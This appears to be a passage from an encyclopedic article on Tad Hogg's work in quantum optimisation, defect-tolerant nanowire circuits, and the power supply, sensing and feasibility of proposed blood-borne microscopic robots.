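Other researchers had already run quantum games on real qubits. The first experiment used a two-qubit NMR machine, and its payoffs came within about 8% of theory. But the researchers loaded the strategies in advance in these experiments, and according to *Quantum games*, no independent players had played on quantum hardware in real time by 2018. The hardware has since improved. *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment that ran the prisoner's dilemma on IBM quantum computers and a 2026 experiment on a related multiplayer game.

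### The return to quantum optimisation

Hogg took up quantum computing again with the NASA group. In 2021 he published the journal version of the image-generation study, which used a quantum annealer to carry out a noisy form of adiabatic optimisation. QAOA, his main subject at NASA, also resembles the 2003 experiment, except that the strengths of its operations are adjustable. *Quantum Alternating Operator Ansatz (QAOA) beyond low depth with gradually changing unitaries* (2023) brings the two approaches closer by changing the operations gradually over many rounds. Hadfield et al. and Sud et al. both cite Hogg's early papers on quantum search and optimisation, including one written with Dmitriy Portnov.

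### Circuits with random connections

Hogg worked on a basic manufacturing problem in molecular electronics, circuits that use single molecules or thin layers of them as switches. A nanowire crossbar has two layers of parallel wires, one lying across the other, with a switch at each crossing. The wires can be too fine to draw reliably with the optical printing used for ordinary chips. The parts can assemble themselves instead, but then manufacturers can't choose exactly which outside wire touches which nanowire.

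The spare wires that Hogg and Yong Chen proposed can make up for this, as a simple calculation shows. If an outside circuit has to pick out any one of 100 nanowires by a binary address, 7 bits are enough with exact wiring, because 2⁷ = 128. If the nanowires get random 7-bit addresses instead, about 39 pairs will share an address, and the circuit can't tell the two nanowires in a pair apart. With random 20-bit addresses, the chance of even one shared address is only about 0.5%. The makers then have to measure which address each nanowire received, but they don't have to place any connection precisely.

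HP had a broader programme on such circuits. *Limit on the Addressability of Fault-Tolerant Nanowire Decoders* (2009) cites several of the programme's papers and patents, by Philip Kuekes, Greg Snider, Stanley Williams and others. They include a 2000 patent on a crossbar memory and a 2001 patent on a demultiplexer, the circuit that selects a nanowire. Another cited design uses an error-correcting code for the addresses, so that a few broken connections don't make the circuit select the wrong wire.

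The switches are also unreliable. If just 1% fail, a crossbar with 100 wires in each direction has practically no chance of being perfect, since all 10,000 switches would have to work. Defect-tolerant logic uses only the working switches. If a circuit needs ten rows, each with the same five switches working, and 10% of switches are bad, each row has a 59% chance of being usable. A crossbar with exactly ten rows would work about once in 200 attempts, but one with 25 rows would have enough good rows 98% of the time.

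In real circuits, different rows need different switches, so finding an arrangement that avoids every defect is a constraint problem like those Hogg had studied at PARC. *Defect-Tolerant CMOL Cell Assignment via Satisfiability* (2007), which is not Hogg's work, solves it as a constraint problem for circuits that combine nanowires with conventional chips. Its method finds a working layout whenever one exists.

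Later simulations supported the general idea that a circuit can work despite many faults. In *Efficient neuro-fuzzy system and its Memristor Crossbar-based Hardware Implementation* (2011), a crossbar still modelled mathematical functions with acceptable accuracy when about half its switches were faulty. However, that circuit needed only approximate answers, whereas ordinary logic has to be exact. It was also unclear whether crossbars would prevail over other designs. *Assessing Random Dynamical Network Architectures for Nanoelectronics* (2008) found little agreement among researchers about which technology or architecture was most promising.

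## How would Hogg power and control microscopic robots, and how far does the work go?

Hogg's microscopic robots would be spheres about two micrometres (0.002 mm) across, narrow enough for the smallest blood vessels. They would get power from glucose and oxygen in the blood or from ultrasound, and each would follow simple rules based on what it senses nearby. Nobody can build such robots yet, so all of his results come from calculations and simulations. Some results depend only on the physics of blood and would hold for any robot of that size, while others assume materials that nobody can make.

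### From self-assembly to robots in the blood

Hogg was already considering tiny robots in a 1998 paper on robust self-assembly. Hogg recommended highly designable structures, which many sets of components can form, and explained why a few structures should be far more designable than the rest. If a structure consists of independent parts, its designability is the product of theirs. Ten parts give about 1,000 ways to make the whole if each can form in two ways, and about a million if each can form in four. The structure's energy gap is only as wide as the narrowest gap among its parts, so one fragile part makes the whole structure fragile.

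Real parts interact, so the multiplication is approximate. But Hogg thought the search for such principles was mostly a computational problem, and that people could therefore start on it long before they could build anything. His later work on robots is based on the same reasoning.

In 2006, while at HP Labs, Hogg gave the robots a specific task in *Distributed Control of Microscopic Robots in Biomedical Applications* (preprint dated June 2018). They must find a patch, the size of a single cell, that releases a protein signalling injury or infection. The patch is on the wall of one of about 500,000 small blood vessels in a cubic centimetre of tissue. A billion robots, weighing about 4 milligrams in total, search for it as they drift with the blood. A blood sample would probably miss the patch because the protein is so diluted in the whole blood supply, but near the patch its concentration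 is 300 times the background level.

Each robot counts the protein molecules that reach its surface. A count of about ten or more within 10 milliseconds indicates that it is passing the source. It needs no map and no messages from other robots. In 10 milliseconds, a robot catches on average 0.08 molecules at the background level and 23 close to the source. It takes about 30 milliseconds to pass the source.

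The threshold has to be high because there are many chances for error. About 8,000 robots a second enter vessels in the tissue, but only about one a minute enters the right vessel. By the paper's formula, a threshold of three molecules would produce about 60 false alarms a second. With a threshold of ten, chance alone would produce less than one false alarm in ten thousand years, although a broken sensor could still cause one.

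Hogg found that about 20 minutes is enough for a reliable diagnosis. If the robots are to release a drug, he sets a stricter test, requiring that a thousand robots find the source before a single one raises a false alarm. Meeting this test takes about a day, mainly because so few robots pass through the right vessel.

As in the work on computational ecologies, Hogg wrote equations for the average behaviour of a large population rather than simulating each robot. He divided the robots into those still monitoring and those that had detected something. The model vessel contains only fluid, robots and the protein, whereas blood cells would take up 20% to 40% of the space in a real one.

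### How much power the blood can supply

A fuel cell in each robot would react glucose with oxygen. The reaction uses six oxygen molecules for every glucose molecule, and blood plasma contains much less oxygen than glucose, so oxygen limits the power.

A robot also can't collect oxygen faster than the molecules drift to its surface. For a sphere, the greatest possible rate is

J = 4πDrc,

where *D* measures how quickly oxygen diffuses, *r* is the robot's radius and *c* is the oxygen concentration around it. In a lung capillary, a robot with a radius of one micrometre can collect 1.8 billion molecules a second, enough for about 600 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). A human cell uses roughly 100. Covering more of the robot with pumps would hardly help, since pumps on a few percent of the surface already catch most of the molecules that arrive.

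Earlier studies had considered small groups of robots, which compete with their neighbours for oxygen but hardly affect the body as a whole. Hogg (2023), in *Chemical Power for Swarms of Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels*, turned to the billions of robots that medical uses might need. He followed a small volume of blood around an average one-minute loop from the lungs through the body and back. Robots and tissue remove oxygen from the plasma along the way, and red blood cells release more. If every robot takes all the oxygen it can, the results are:

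| Robots in the blood | Average power per robot | Lowest power per robot | Heat from all robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 460 pW | 380 pW | 9 W |
| 100 billion | 325 pW | 240 pW | 65 W |
| 1 trillion | 120 pW | none | 240 W |

A resting body produces about 100 watts, so a trillion robots would more than triple its heat output. In this model, the robots would still leave enough oxygen for most resting tissue, because the worst shortage comes in the veins, after the blood has passed through the capillaries. The vein walls might get too little oxygen, since they also take it from the blood inside them.

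### Long and short paths through the body

Blood takes much longer to travel through some parts of the body than others, so Hogg replaced the single average loop with a network of ten paths. In the 2024 model, blood takes about 3 seconds to pass through the heart muscle's own vessels, 15 seconds through the kidney circuit and 2 minutes through the legs. A small part of the flow passes through narrow slits in the spleen and takes more than 12 minutes.

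The network model confirms that tens of billions of robots could each draw hundreds of picowatts throughout the body with little effect on total oxygen. A trillion robots would seriously deplete oxygen in places, especially the legs, the liver and the part of the spleen where blood flows slowly. Oxygen is lowest in medium-sized veins at the end of long paths, just before they join veins from shorter paths.

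A simple calculation shows why the junction matters. When two veins with oxygen concentrations *c*₁ and *c*₂ and flows *F*₁ and *F*₂ merge, the concentration in the combined blood is

c = (c₁F₁ + c₂F₂)/(F₁ + F₂).

Suppose blood from the legs, flowing at 0.6 litres a minute with an oxygen concentration of 0.5 units, meets blood from the kidneys, flowing at 1 litre a minute with a concentration of 2 units. The flow rates are Hogg's, and the concentrations are only for illustration. The mixture has a concentration of (0.3 + 2)/1.6 = 1.44 units, nearly three times the level in the leg vein just upstream.

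The formula assumes the two streams mix completely. Hogg checked this for veins about 2 millimetres wide and found that the streams still flowed side by side several millimetres past the junction. He expects full mixing within a few centimetres. That looks optimistic because, by his own rule of thumb, diffusion alone would need about 3,000 vessel widths, or several metres. Unless the flow stirs the blood, low-oxygen streams could reach further into the larger veins than the model predicts.

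Between the safe and harmful numbers of robots, the outcome depends on the patient. Hogg tried 100 random variations of the blood flow with 300 billion robots. In about half, the worst-affected tissue did roughly as well as with 100 billion robots, and in the rest it did nearly as badly as with a trillion.

He proposes several remedies besides using fewer robots:

- **Oxygen tanks.** A tank that supplies 100 picowatts for a minute would fill about a third of the robot and take some 20 trips through the lungs to fill. Robots that draw on their tanks during every long loop would rarely have much in them. It works better to wait until the tank is full.
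- **Separate oxygen carriers.** Small robots fill their tanks faster, because halving the radius cuts the filling time to a quarter. The 2023 paper's best design uses 43 small carriers for each working robot. Freitas had proposed an oxygen-carrying robot of this general kind in the 1990s.
- **Limits on use.** Robots heading for the legs could take less oxygen in the arteries, while those on short paths take as much as they like.
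- **Choice of path.** Robots that can steer could stay on short loops or avoid the slits in the spleen.

The body would also react to a loss of oxygen, for instance by pumping more blood, but only after a delay. Hogg warns that large changes in the robots' power use could therefore make breathing unstable. Delayed information caused a similar problem among the programs in his computational ecologies.

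### Ultrasound and the sense of touch

Ultrasound from devices on the skin would power the robots without using up the patient's oxygen. In *Acoustic Power Management by Swarms of Microscopic Robots*, each robot has 20 tiny pistons that move in and out as the sound pressure rises and falls. Close to the skin, one piston supplies 84 picowatts at 100 kilohertz. The pistons make fewer strokes per second at lower frequencies, and tissue absorbs more of the sound at higher ones.

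The method works much better through soft tissue than through lung. At 100 kilohertz, 20 centimetres of soft tissue absorbs about 28% of the sound's power, but 5 centimetres of lung absorbs 99%. The robots absorb sound too, so those near the skin leave less for those deeper in the body. If they coordinate when and where they collect energy, a few hundred billion robots could get tens of picowatts each on average.

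Robots also need to know where they are. Hogg's *Identifying Vessel Branching from Fluid Stresses on Microscopic Robots* (2020) showed how a robot could recognise a fork in a capillary from the forces of the fluid on its surface. Because a fork and a bend can produce almost identical patterns of force, the robot compares the current pattern with the one from 10 milliseconds earlier, after correcting for its own rotation. The pattern often changes sharply at a fork but usually changes little in a bend.

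This comparison is unreliable near the middle of the vessel, so Hogg added the robot's earlier distance from the wall and the current pattern of forces as inputs. A standard statistical classifier combines all three into a score. It scores a path through a fork higher than one around a bend 98.6% of the time. Random errors of up to about 10% in the inputs make little difference. However, the simulated vessels are flat and contain no blood cells, and the robot recognises a fork only on reaching it, which leaves little time to steer.

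### Freitas, Merkle and mechanical computers

Robert Freitas has been Hogg's main collaborator in this field. Many of the physical estimates in Hogg's papers, from the size of capillaries to the strength of tank walls, come from Freitas's *Nanomedicine* books. Because the two men share so many assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence that a design would work.

Both also worked with Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who helped invent public-key cryptography. In 2018, the three and several colleagues published *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*. It describes a computer made of stiff rods and hinges, in which the position of a rod represents a 0 or a 1. The rods and hinges form two kinds of device. A lock lets either of two rods move, but never both at once. A balance passes a push to whichever side is free to move. Together, locks and balances can perform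 any logical operation and store the results, which is enough for a general-purpose computer.

The design needs no gears, springs or sliding parts. Simulations suggested that a molecular version would use far less energy than an electronic computer, but the group had not built a working version of any size. Such a computer would suit a robot powered by ultrasound because the robot's pistons could drive it directly, without first producing electricity.

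### Could anyone make the parts?

Hogg's papers deal mostly with two of the three tasks he set out in his Foresight seminar, controlling single machines and directing large numbers of them. They deal much less with the third, discovering designs that someone could build. Building such machines would probably require molecular manufacturing, and scientists disagree about whether that is possible. The best-known critic, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, argued that a machine could not place atoms one by one. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the tiny space where a reaction takes place, and the atoms being placed would stick to them. K. Eric Drexler replied that his proposal involved no such fingers. A machine would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds, much as enzymes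 and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only certain materials.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the question in about 2015 and found no generally accepted proof or refutation. A US National Academy of Sciences report had identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future factories could do. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought the approach might work for a limited range of materials. The National Academy's position seems the most reasonable, since the calculations may be right but only experiments can show whether the parts would work.

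The dispute affects some of Hogg's results much more than others. The limit on oxygen comes from diffusion and blood circulation, so it would apply to a robot of this size however it was made. But his moving parts depend on very low friction. In his 2013 paper on swimming robots, Hogg assumes that surfaces slide past each other with about one ten-thousandth of the friction measured in existing micromachines, and his ultrasound pistons rely on the same assumption. At the measured friction, his formula implies that a piston near the skin would yield at most about 5 picowatts, compared with as much as 116 in his design.

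### The robots built in 2025

The closest real machines to Hogg's designs come from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes robots with a processor, memory, temperature sensors and a means of propulsion, all on a chip too small to see with the naked eye.

| | Lassiter and colleagues | Hogg's proposed robots |
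|---|---|---|
| Size | 210 × 340 × 50 micrometres | Sphere 2 micrometres across |
| Power | About 100,000 pW, from light | Up to several hundred pW, from blood or ultrasound |
| Movement | 3–5 micrometres a second | Drifting, or swimming at one to hundreds of micrometres a second |
| Sensing | Temperature | Chemicals and fluid forces |
| Communication | Receives light signals and replies by moving | Sound, over about 100 micrometres |
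| Status | Built and tested in liquid | Calculated and simulated |

The chip has about 850,000 times the volume of one of Hogg's robots and is at least 20 times too wide for a capillary. Power is another obstacle to shrinking it. Its designers kept the processor's leakage, the power that escapes through the transistors, below 15,000 picowatts. Even a tenth of that would exceed the average power that one of Hogg's robots could draw from the blood. His 2006 paper allows less than 0.1 picowatts for 10,000 logic operations a second, but that figure assumes molecular electronics that did not yet exist.

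The robots that have been built show that a machine too small to see can follow its own program. In one test, a robot compared each temperature reading with the last. It moved off in an arc if the water had become colder and turned on the spot if the water had become warmer. This rule led it to warmer water without further instructions, although it still needed an outside light for power. The robot had only about 500 bits of memory and could not communicate directly with other robots.

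Moving through the body would be much harder. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Autonomous Microrobot Navigation and Intervention in Simulated Blood Capillaries* (2026), Drotleff, Tovey and colleagues noted that even the most advanced robots built so far only swim along surfaces. They trained simulated robots to follow a chemical signal through a network of capillaries, and 80% of training runs succeeded with the best combination of size and speed. But the simulated blood moved at only micrometres a second, while real capillary blood moves at roughly 500 to 800 micrometres a second. To swim against that flow, a robot of this size would have to cover about a thousand times its own length every second. Hogg's 2006 robots drift with the blood, but any that missed a branch and had to turn back would need to swim against it.
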